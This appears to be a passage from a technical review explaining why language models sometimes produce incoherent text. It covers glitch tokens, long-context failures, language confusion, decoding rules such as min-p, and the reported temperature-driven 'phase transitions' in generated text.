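Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat and spell the tokens in their vocabularies and to count each token's characters. They set the temperature to 0, so the program always took the most likely token. They sorted the wrong answers into five types, and the table gives each type's share for the repetition task.

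| Type of wrong answer | Example | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | "wurden" becomes "werden" | 2% | 27% |
| Unrelated word | "davidjl" becomes "justice" | 1% | 16% |
| Question or stock phrase instead of an answer | "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 24% | 27% |
| Refusal | "Sorry, but I can not assist with that" | 1% | 0% |
| Random characters | "]!=" becomes "]=!=" | 72% | 30% |

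Li and colleagues use the category in the last row only for tokens made up entirely of punctuation and other non-letters, so it supports LeCun's prediction of complete nonsense less strongly than it appears to. GPT-4 answered a string of symbols with a slightly different string of symbols, which is an error but hardly complete nonsense. When a token contained letters, the models mostly returned a similar word, a wrong word or an evasion.

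Longer answers could be fluent but completely off the subject. Asked about "TheNitrome", an older OpenAI model wrote about curry dishes. When the prompt had a space after "The", which changes the tokens, the model correctly described a game studio. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced an under-trained token with something else and then could not tell the two apart. In other cases the output became repetitive.

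Under-trained tokens seem to make predictions less certain. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a method that finds glitch tokens by searching for those that give the next-token distribution the highest entropy. On ten models, it found them more accurately than earlier methods. Even when the distribution is unusually spread out, its most likely token can still begin a readable answer.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, recorded the activity inside Llama 2 7B on prompts with normal and with glitch tokens. In each layer, the values for normal tokens clustered together, while those for glitch tokens scattered widely, most of all in the later layers. This scatter differs from the fading signal that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers, and it gives no particular reason to expect a default prediction.

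Zhang and colleagues counted as a glitch token every token that the chat version of Llama 2 7B failed to repeat exactly, which came to 6,425 out of 32,000. Land and Bartolo, using a stricter test, had confirmed only 20 in the base model. Looser tests also catch tokens that must have appeared in the training data. Li and colleagues' examples include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and their glitch tokens make up about 2 per cent of all the tokens in two large collections of ChatGPT conversations.

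### Counts in newer models

In the largest recent count, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models on repeating, spelling and counting. Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model from Alibaba, failed at least one of the three tasks on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, or 12 per cent. It failed to repeat 7 per cent of its vocabulary. Gemma 4 31B failed at least one task on 14 per cent of its tokens. Many of these tokens are probably familiar ones that the models cannot spell, so these figures, too, are a poor measure of how many tokens the models never saw.

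A count closer to Land and Bartolo's comes from gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in 2025. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings. That is about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss* lists as 201,088 tokens. Nearly all are reserved placeholders or bytes that hardly occur in ordinary text, and users would seldom type either. A commenter on the article objected that the size of an embedding depends on several things besides how often the token occurred.

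A token that occurred only a few times in training can still cause errors. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses nearly the same vocabulary, to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It replied with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned something about the Abkhaz word's meaning but couldn't reproduce the word itself.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the token itself causes the failure. They left the model and the text unchanged and replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. One model had described "fortawesome", a name from web design, as a fort-building game, but after the replacement it gave a relevant answer about a library of icons. Searching for the best split of each token repaired 85 per cent of the glitch tokens on average. Undoing the last merge repaired about 40 per cent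 in the three models where they tried it. So the token is often the cause, but some splits into familiar tokens work better than others.

A glitch token in ordinary prose also has little effect on how well a model predicts the text after it. Tang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens that followed a glitch token, and found that replacing the glitch token lowered the log loss on them by only 3.8 per cent on average. The surrounding prose gave the models enough context to make their predictions, which a prompt containing little besides the glitch token would not.

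Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the source they cite describes a different phenomenon. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) reports strange replies to the common words "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss attributes these replies to the model continuing the unfinished prompt as a base model would, writing the text that the user seemed about to supply.

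### Texts longer than any in training

A language model must also represent each token's position in the text. GPT-2 has a learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions and none for the 1,025th. Most current models instead use *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate parts of a token's internal vector by angles that grow with its position, some quickly and some slowly. This lets the network take the distance between two tokens into account when it compares them. The angles can be calculated for any position, but the slowest rotations complete only part of a turn within the longest training text, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training.

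Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, tested the first Llama 7B model on books. Meta had trained the model on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its *perplexity*, the exponential of the log loss, was 7.2 at that length and above 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. In nats, the loss rose from 2.0 to more than 6.9.

A different failure occurs when a program discards the oldest tokens to save memory. *Attention* is the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. The weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models put much of the unneeded weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are. When the program discards these first tokens, their weight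 shifts to other tokens and disturbs the result.

On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.4 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.6, so the content of the first tokens hardly mattered. The loss was 8.5 nats without the first tokens and 1.7 with them, compared with 10.4 for a uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens.

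These cases are the closest in this section to what LeCun described, although the text was ordinary English prose. A high loss can come from predictions that are nearly uniform or confidently wrong, and text sampled from either would be hard to read. The failure is also abrupt because every later prediction depends on the same disturbed mechanism, whereas a glitch token is only one token among many.

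Chen and colleagues addressed this by compressing the position numbers. For a model trained on 2,048 tokens to read 8,192, they divide every position by four, which keeps all the angles within the range seen in training. They then train the model for up to 1,000 more steps so that it adapts to the finer spacing. A later method, YaRN, compresses the slow rotations and leaves the fast ones unchanged, because the fast ones have already gone through full turns in training.

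Developers now also train on long texts directly. Meta extended Llama 3.1's context window from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* states that its models use rotary embeddings and support up to 128,000 tokens. The network in gpt-oss can also give earlier tokens less than its full attention weight, so it doesn't have to put the remainder on the first tokens. Users of current chatbots therefore rarely see a collapse of this kind.

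### Slipping into the wrong language

Many models have seen far more English than any other language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested how often this leads a model to answer in a language the user did not want. They gave models prompts in 15 languages and measured the share of replies in which every line was in the right language. When the prompt was in the same language as the expected reply, that share was about 99 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's Command R+, but less than half for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

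Many of the failures were replies written entirely in English. These can be coherent, and the model has only defaulted to the language it handles best. Other replies switched language partway through or contained a single foreign word, which looks more like incoherent text.

Marchisio and colleagues found that the next-token distribution tended to be flatter at the points where the language changed, with more tokens sharing the probability. Higher temperatures made language confusion more frequent, and lower ones made it less frequent. These results support two steps of the popular claim, that uncertainty spreads the probability over more tokens and that a random draw then picks an unsuitable one. But the wrong token is often a word with a suitable meaning in another language, so the model is still using its knowledge of the subject.

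Unfamiliarity with the language is only part of the cause. In the same study, base models and models fine-tuned mostly in English were more prone to language confusion. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced it, as did fine-tuning in several languages. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric LLMs* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) traced the failure to the network's final layers, where internal signals become words in a particular language. Changing a small set of neurons there prevented many of the switches.

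*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) covers newer models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss. It reports that confusion is infrequent and that, when it occurs, a token in the right language is usually among the top predictions. The last layer's rows also tend to be longer for tokens of well-represented languages, which makes those tokens more likely to be sampled. A filter that blocks tokens from unsuitable languages often reduced confusion about tenfold. Software faults can also produce stray foreign characters.

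### The seahorse emoji

A prompt may also call for output that doesn't exist. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In September 2025, users noticed that chatbots asked for one often produced a fish, horse or shell emoji, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes for hundreds of words.

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B whether a seahorse emoji exists. They answered yes every time. There is no such emoji, although many people also remember seeing one. Vogel then applied Llama's last layer to the signals in its earlier layers, a method known as the *logit lens*, to see which tokens they were closest to. Shortly before the output, the signal corresponded to a mixture of "sea", "horse" and emoji.

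For a fish emoji, a similar mixture leads to the right character. For a seahorse, the last layer has no matching emoji, so the highest score goes to a similar one, such as a tropical fish. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the context, where the network can recognise it as a fish, and the most likely continuation is a correction. The next attempt fails for the same reason. Vogel examined the internal signals of only one model, though the explanation fits the behaviour of the others. Nearly all the wrong emoji have to do with the sea or with horses, so the errors are not random.

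### Scrambled words

Some text that looks far stranger than any of this causes little trouble. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the letters in each word, so that "the cat sat on the mat" might become "het tca ats no het mta". The tokenizer then splits longer words into pieces that seldom occur together, so the input is almost certainly new to the model. GPT-4 still restored the sentences almost perfectly, removing 95 per cent of the *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes separating the scrambled sentence from the original. Other models of the time did much worse.

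In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of unfamiliar tokens by splitting ordinary words in ways the tokenizer never would, without changing the spelling. Across 20 benchmarks, fine-tuned models kept up to 93 per cent of their normal performance when the splits were random, and up to 91 per cent when every character was a separate token. Tang and colleagues' repair for glitch tokens also depends on models being able to handle words split in unusual ways.

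A model can read words with shuffled letters if it has learned which letters its tokens contain and which words those letters can form, but that knowledge is uneven. The typos that Suresh and colleagues added to exam questions were much milder than shuffled letters, yet they clearly lowered the score of the small Llama 3.1 8B. The network has learned almost nothing about what a glitch token means or how to spell it, even though the token looks harmless and is often an ordinary name without a space.

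## How random sampling acts on an uncertain prediction

When a prediction is uncertain, the program may write the most likely token or one from the tail, depending on how it chooses. Developers call this selection step *decoding*.

The simplest way to choose a token is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely one. Its output turns into word salad only if the model gives the highest probability to tokens that don't fit. Programs rarely use it, because it gives only one text per prompt and that text tends to be repetitive (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*). Most programs draw tokens at random instead.

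### Temperature

The temperature $T$ divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between the scores, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Higher temperatures narrow the gaps, and for very large $T$ the distribution becomes nearly flat. The table shows the effect on the invented scores for "The cat sat on the".

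| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| floor | 2 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| couch | 1 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.174 |
| of | −1 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.064 |

At a temperature of 2 the program writes "of" about once in 16 draws, compared with once in 83 at a temperature of 1. Tokens keep the same ranking by probability at every temperature, but a temperature of $T$ raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power $1/T$. A token 100 times less likely than another at a temperature of 1 becomes 10 times less likely at 2, and 10,000 times less likely at 0.5.

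### Rules for cutting off the tail

A low temperature makes the tail of unlikely tokens less probable, but it also favours the top token over other good ones. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. Truncation rules differ in which tokens they remove.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Kept after "The cat sat on the" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The most likely one | mat |
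| Top-k | The $k$ most likely | mat, floor (k = 2) |
| Top-p, or nucleus sampling | The smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ | mat, floor, couch (p = 0.95) |
| Min-p | All with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | mat, floor, couch (fraction 0.1) |
| Eta | All above a threshold that falls when entropy is high | all four |

Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens in every context. With $k = 40$, it keeps 39 wrong countries after "Vänern is the largest lake in" and removes thousands of good words after "The".

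Top-p keeps more tokens when the distribution is flatter, but it can remove good alternatives when the model is confident. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald". Top-p at 0.95 then removes every other next token, including any with a probability of several per cent.

Min-p comes from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*. It keeps token $i$ if

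$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" 98.3 per cent, but at a temperature of 3 this falls to 34.4 per cent. Top-p then still lets in "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

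Eta sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed, keeps every token with a probability above

$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\; e^{-H}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.0009. The term $e^{-H}$ is the probability that each token would have in a flat distribution of the same entropy. With this $\epsilon$, the threshold is 3 per cent of that probability and never more than 0.09 per cent. That is low enough to keep "of" in the four-word example, because the rule is meant for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

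Programs also differ in whether they apply the temperature before or after truncation. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, since temperature doesn't change their order. Top-p and min-p keep more tokens if a high temperature has already flattened the distribution. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) notes that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, truncates first by default.

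### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation of why truncation helps. Because training makes a model hedge by leaving a little probability on almost every word, they describe its predictions as a mixture of two distributions:

$$P_\theta = \lambda P^{*} + (1-\lambda)\, Q$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's next-token distribution in a given context, $P^{*}$ is the true distribution of English in that context, and $Q$ is a *smoothing distribution* that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. A word sampled from $P_\theta$ comes from $P^{*}$ with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise it comes from $Q$ and is close to uniformly random. Truncation is meant to undo this mixing by keeping only the words that have nonzero probability under $P^{*}$.

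The argument relies on three assumptions:

- $Q$ is nearly flat, so that each word's probability under it lies within a small fraction $\delta$ of $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.
- $\lambda$ is close to 1 in every context, for example at least 0.8.
- The model hedges less in contexts where the true distribution has high entropy.

The first two assumptions imply that a word which never fits the context can have a probability of at most $(1+\delta)(1-0.8)/V$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this is about 0.0004 per cent. Any word clearly above that limit must be a possible continuation, so removing it is a mistake. The third assumption justifies lowering the threshold as the entropy rises, as eta sampling does.

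The effect of smoothing is clearest in the n-gram model that produced "uncle cowork Carssoild". Without the flat distribution, the same kind of model could use only continuations it had counted, and it produced locally coherent English about a drone's flight controller.

"Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" treats a language model's predictions as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution, which it calls an idealized assumption for neural models. The support is indirect. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1, top-p sampling raised the score of the smallest GPT-2 from 0.59 to about 0.88 and that of the largest from 0.88 to 0.94. The smaller gain for the largest model fits the idea that a better model has less smoothing to remove. When people compared the endings of long documents, they found the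 one produced by eta sampling more plausible in 53 per cent of cases and the one produced by top-p in 40 per cent.

However, the assumption that $Q$ is flat is doubtful. In the Pythia model that Stolfo and colleagues studied, uncertain predictions moved closer to word frequencies. If $Q$ follows the same pattern, common words such as "of" receive far more of the misplaced probability than rare words do, and a threshold that removes rare nonsense may still let misplaced common words through.

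### A worked example

Suppose that 20 tokens fit the context and share 98 per cent of the probability equally, while 100,000 unfitting tokens share the other 2 per cent. Each fitting token has a probability of 4.9 per cent and is 245,000 times as likely as any one token from the tail. Even so, one draw in 50 comes from the tail. If every position in a text looked like this, the chance of writing 200 tokens, or about 150 words, without a single one from the tail would be

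$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2 per cent. This is pessimistic in one respect, because many tokens in real text are almost certain. It is optimistic in another, because it ignores the effect of a bad token on the predictions that follow.

At temperature $T$, the ratio of the tail's total probability to that of the fitting tokens is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{20} \times \left(\frac{1}{245{,}000}\right)^{1/T}$$

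At a temperature of 0.7 the tail's share drops to about 0.01 per cent, and the chance of 200 fitting tokens in a row rises to 98 per cent. At 1.5 the tail's share grows to about 56 per cent. Each fitting token is still about 3,900 times as likely as each tail token, but there are 5,000 times as many tail tokens as fitting ones.

At the original temperature of 1, top-p at 0.95 removes every tail token. The first 19 fitting tokens cover 93.1 per cent of the probability, so the rule adds the twentieth, reaches 98 per cent and stops. If the program applies a temperature of 1.5 before top-p, the rule keeps about 91,000 tail tokens, which together hold 54 per cent of the probability left after truncation. Truncating first avoids this, because the tail tokens are gone before the higher temperature can make them more likely.

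In an unfamiliar context, again at a temperature of 1, the same 20 tokens might share only 60 per cent of the probability, leaving 40 per cent for the tail. To reach 95 per cent, top-p has to include 87,500 tokens from the tail. These hold 37 per cent of the probability that remains, so the chance of drawing ten fitting tokens in a row is about 1 per cent. Min-p at 0.1 removes every token with a probability below 0.3 per cent. This removes the whole tail, because each tail token has a probability of 0.0004 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for each fitting token.

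The next table shows the tail's share of the probability after each rule is applied, and adds a case where the tail starts with 60 per cent.

| Rule | Tail starts at 2% | Tail starts at 40% | Tail starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 | 37% | 58% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

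Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes at most 5 per cent of the probability. A cutoff based on total probability is therefore least effective when filtering would help most, as when an unfamiliar prompt leads the model to put a lot of probability on unfitting tokens.

Eta sampling fails in the last column for a different reason. The entropy there is 8.8 nats, which lowers the threshold to 0.00046 per cent. Each tail token has a probability of 0.0006 per cent, so the rule keeps them. The rule treats high entropy as a sign that many words fit, but high entropy can also come from missing knowledge. Both heavier tails also break the assumption that $\lambda$ is at least 0.8.

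Top-k does well here partly because $k$ happens to be close to the number of tokens that fit. The example also has a clear gap between good and bad tokens, which real distributions often lack.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p looks like the best choice in this example, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it is also better in practice. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At a temperature of 1, the model solved 30.9 per cent of the problems with min-p, 27.7 per cent with top-p and 17.5 per cent without truncation. At 1.5, it solved 18.4 per cent with min-p and almost none with top-p or without truncation.

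At a temperature of 2, Mistral 7B scored 26.3 per cent with min-p and 6.5 per cent with top-p on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Blind guessing would score 25 per cent. Min-p evidently kept the model writing answers in a usable form, but a score so close to chance is little evidence of how well it reasoned.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B and concluded that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. The paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

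Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and rejected the original paper's conclusions. The original analysis had left out the ratings for plain sampling without truncation, which were a third of all the human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons between min-p and either plain sampling or top-p, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than min-p.

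The critics then ran a large experiment on GSM8K, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. They compared each rule's best score when all the rules had the same number of settings to choose from. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, it scored higher than the others for two of 12 models.

They also found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p in a test where another language model judged the writing. For that test, the min-p paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. Its authors withdrew a claim that projects using min-p had 1.1 million stars on GitHub, after explaining that they had searched the site for "min-p". In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the re-analysis began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying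 to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that he could make any method win by choosing which results to present.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the new data that min-p led only in settings where it was rated lower than in other settings, so a user who wanted the best text would have no reason to choose min-p.

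The criticism of the human ratings and the reporting is convincing. The GSM8K experiment is less decisive about high temperatures because it compares each sampling rule's best score. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, GSM8K scores were highest at low temperatures, where the rules barely differ. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures.

La Rosa compared four truncation rules, including top-p and min-p, on ten open models. Six of the models kept most of their accuracy up to a temperature of 1.3. For those six, no rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Nearly all the differences were under three percentage points, although the data could not exclude a gain of up to nine points. The other four models often produced unusable output at 1.3, and every rule improved their accuracy there. This makes sense of both sides'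 results, because truncation repairs damage from a high temperature and the choice of rule hardly matters when there is little damage.

### Rules that adapt to the whole distribution

Min-p takes only the top token's probability into account. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, object that two distributions can share the same top probability and differ widely in the rest. Their rule, top-H, adds tokens in order of probability for as long as the entropy $H(q)$ of the kept set satisfies

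$$H(q) \le 0.4\, H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the full distribution. In the worked example with a tail of 2 per cent, top-H keeps only three of the 20 fitting tokens. With a tail of 40 per cent it keeps 16 of them and nothing from the tail. With a tail of 60 per cent the limit has risen so far that about 4,000 tail tokens get in, with nearly 6 per cent of the remaining probability. That is much better than top-p or eta sampling, but the rule still becomes more permissive as the model becomes less certain.

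On GSM8K at a temperature of 2, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39 per cent with top-H, 14 per cent with min-p and 3 per cent with top-p. Some of the baseline scores are puzzling. Min-p scored 49 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 58 per cent at 1.5, although one would expect the less random setting to score higher.

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, propose a rule without any setting to tune. It keeps every token whose probability is at least

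$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. In the worked example this comes to 4.8 per cent for the light tail and 1.8 per cent for the 40 per cent tail, so the rule keeps exactly the 20 fitting tokens in both cases. When the good tokens are not equally likely, it is much stricter. After "The cat sat on the", the threshold is 50 per cent and only "mat" survives. Top-H also keeps only "mat".

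These rules may therefore be robust partly because they stay close to greedy decoding. Tan and colleagues respond that p-less sampling did significantly better than greedy decoding at creative writing. In maths, its advantage over min-p was smaller with a larger model. Their summary score for GSM8K, which combines accuracy at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, was 0.56 for p-less and 0.52 for min-p with Mistral 7B, but 0.93 and 0.92 with Llama 3 70B.

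Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for the point where the scores drop most sharply. They sort the scores from highest to lowest and calculate, for each position $i$,

$$w_i = \frac{z_i - z_{i+1}}{z_1 - z_V} \cdot \frac{1}{i}$$

The rule cuts after the position with the largest $w_i$. The factor $1/i$ gives more weight to drops near the top of the list. Dividing all the scores by a temperature scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. In the worked example it cuts after the twentieth token, however heavy the tail is.

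At a temperature of 3, Llama 3 8B solved 76 per cent of the GSM8K problems with min-k and 29 per cent with min-p. At a temperature of 1, the scores with top-k, top-p and min-p were within one percentage point of each other, and min-k was only one to two points ahead. This agrees with La Rosa's result.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) replaces the random draw with a search guided by entropy. The method follows several candidate continuations at once and sets their number according to the entropy. It aims to find a text with a high overall probability under the model.

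### When the right token is not near the top

The tests of min-p and its successors used a high temperature to make the predictions uncertain. A high temperature flattens the distribution but leaves the tokens in the same order, so a rule with the right cutoff can still recover the good ones. An unfamiliar prompt can change the order as well as flatten the distribution.

Suppose a model has fallen back to plain word frequencies, so that the $k$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/k$. Min-p at 0.1 then keeps the ten most common tokens, because the tenth is a tenth as likely as the first. The output would be a string of commas and words like "the" and "of". Top-p at 0.95 would keep about 80,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 and produce a more varied jumble. Truncation rules only remove lower-ranked tokens, so they cannot supply a good token that the model did not rank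 highly.

Truncation also removes tokens that people would choose. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this with an *exclusion rate*, based on how often the next word in human-written text falls outside the set that a truncation rule would have kept. In early 2023, Ippolito and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the roll of a twenty-sided die, and it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. From this and similar prompts, they estimated that ChatGPT was using top-p at about 0.8, though they noted that the model's own probabilities could also have been uneven.

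A sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens does little harm if it removes a few numbers from a die roll, but on a question about an obscure fact it may remove the answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a correct but very rare name can have a probability as low as the noise around it. If a model gives "Sweden" no more probability than thousands of unrelated tokens after "Vänern is the largest lake in", any rule strict enough to remove those tokens also removes "Sweden".

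## Gibberish from ordinary prompts: high temperature and faulty software

A language model can produce incoherent text from an ordinary prompt if something interferes with the choice of tokens. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that varied only the temperature for the same prompt, and from software faults that made commercial chatbots write nonsense. An unfamiliar prompt cannot be the cause in either case.

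### Turning up the temperature

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*: Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, and Phi-3-Mini, a chat model. The temperature rose from 0.1 in steps of 0.3, with ten texts per step and no truncation. Each text was thousands of words long. At 0.1, Qwen repeated "the act of devouring a man", changing the man to a whale, then a ship, then a man again. At 1.0, Phi was still writing plain English near the end of its text. At 2.8, it began with mock-archaic nonsense and ended with fragments of words and stray punctuation. At moderate temperatures, a text sometimes turned into gibberish, became readable again and then returned to gibberish.

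Mikhaylovskiy measured repetition by calculating how similar in meaning words were at each distance apart, then checking whether the similarity rose and fell at regular intervals. This pattern was strong at low temperatures and absent at 1.0. Mikhaylovskiy calls the change a *phase transition* at about 0.8, using the physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. However, the nearest temperatures tested were 0.7 and 1.0, so the change could lie anywhere between them.

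Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, used far more data. They generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and text length with Pythia 160M, a small base model, again without truncation. The only prompt was a marker for the start of a text. They then replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly one proper noun predicts another later in the text.

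At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation did not fade with distance, because the texts repeated themselves. At 1.6 it faded quickly. At 1.0 it faded slowly, similar to what happens in human-written text. It was proportional to $d^{-0.2}$ for a distance of $d$ words, so a tenfold increase in distance left 63 per cent of the correlation. Below a temperature of about 1, the correlations summed over a whole text kept growing as the text got longer, while above it they levelled off. Nakaishi and colleagues take this as evidence of a phase transition between repetitive and incomprehensible text. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models for five other languages.

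Mikhaylovskiy objected to an earlier version of this work because parts of speech hardly apply to gibberish. Nakaishi and colleagues have since repeated the analysis using only the positions of the spaces and found similar results.

They also argue that human language itself lies at the boundary between repetition and disorder, partly because the model's log loss on human-written text is lowest at a temperature of about 1. This is weak support because training minimises the loss at a temperature of 1, so we would expect a well-trained model to have a higher loss at any other temperature, whether or not a boundary exists there.

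Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for sudden changes without deciding in advance what kind to expect. At each temperature, they estimated how well an ideal classifier could tell texts generated slightly below it from those generated slightly above it. This score peaks where the output changes fast. For Pythia 70M and one sentence from the web, they found peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two and random above the second.

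The peak at 0.02 is where sampling starts to differ from greedy decoding. At that temperature, a token only 5 per cent less likely than the top one under the model's original probabilities becomes 13 times less likely, so chance affects the choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

The peak at 0.5 is less remarkable than it looks, because Arnold and colleagues also saw such a change in a simple program that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores the context. They conclude that "crossover" may be a better name than "phase transition". Each text was only ten tokens long, and the results depended strongly on the prompt. Many other prompts gave a peak near 1, a peak far below 1, or both.

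### Whether the change is a true phase transition

Text can change sharply from good to bad without any interaction between distant words. In the worked example from the previous section, 20 fitting tokens share 98 per cent of the probability at a temperature of 1, and 100,000 unfitting ones share the rest. The table shows the effect of other temperatures if every position in the text starts from these probabilities.

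| Temperature | Chance that one draw comes from the tail | Chance of 200 fitting tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.09% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 14% | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 0.8, most 200-token passages would be clean, while at 1.0 nearly all would be damaged, even though the tail's share grows smoothly. Only 16 per cent of 2,000-token passages would be clean at 0.8. The temperature at which text seems to break down therefore depends partly on how much of it one reads.

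In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense is a change that becomes abrupt only as the system grows without limit. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) tests whether temperature produces such a change in an artificial language. The main version of the language has only 16 different symbols. One symbol at the top of a tree produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten generations, which gives a text of 1,024 tokens. Because Kühn and Rosenow set the rules, they could calculate the exact next-token probabilities without training a network, and then apply a temperature to them.

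They measured the *mutual information* between the last token and the token $r$ places before it, meaning how much knowing one helps in guessing the other. At every temperature they tested, it roughly followed a power law:

$$I(r) \propto r^{-\alpha(T)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ rose smoothly with temperature. At low temperatures, the correlations did not settle at the constant level found in repeating text, and at high temperatures they did not switch to the much faster, exponential decay typical of disorder.

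Kühn and Rosenow explain this with a simplified version that has two symbols. Each step along the tree multiplies the correlation by a factor $q$ below 1. To get from one token to another $r$ places away, one has to climb to a shared ancestor and down again, which takes about $2\log_2 r$ steps. The correlation is therefore

$$q^{\,2\log_2 r} = r^{\,2\log_2 q}$$

which is a power law whatever the value of $q$. When correlations are weak, the mutual information is proportional to their square, so $\alpha = -4\log_2 q$. More noise makes $q$ smaller and the decay steeper, but never changes its form. Kühn and Rosenow caution that noise in this simplified version is not the same thing as sampling temperature.

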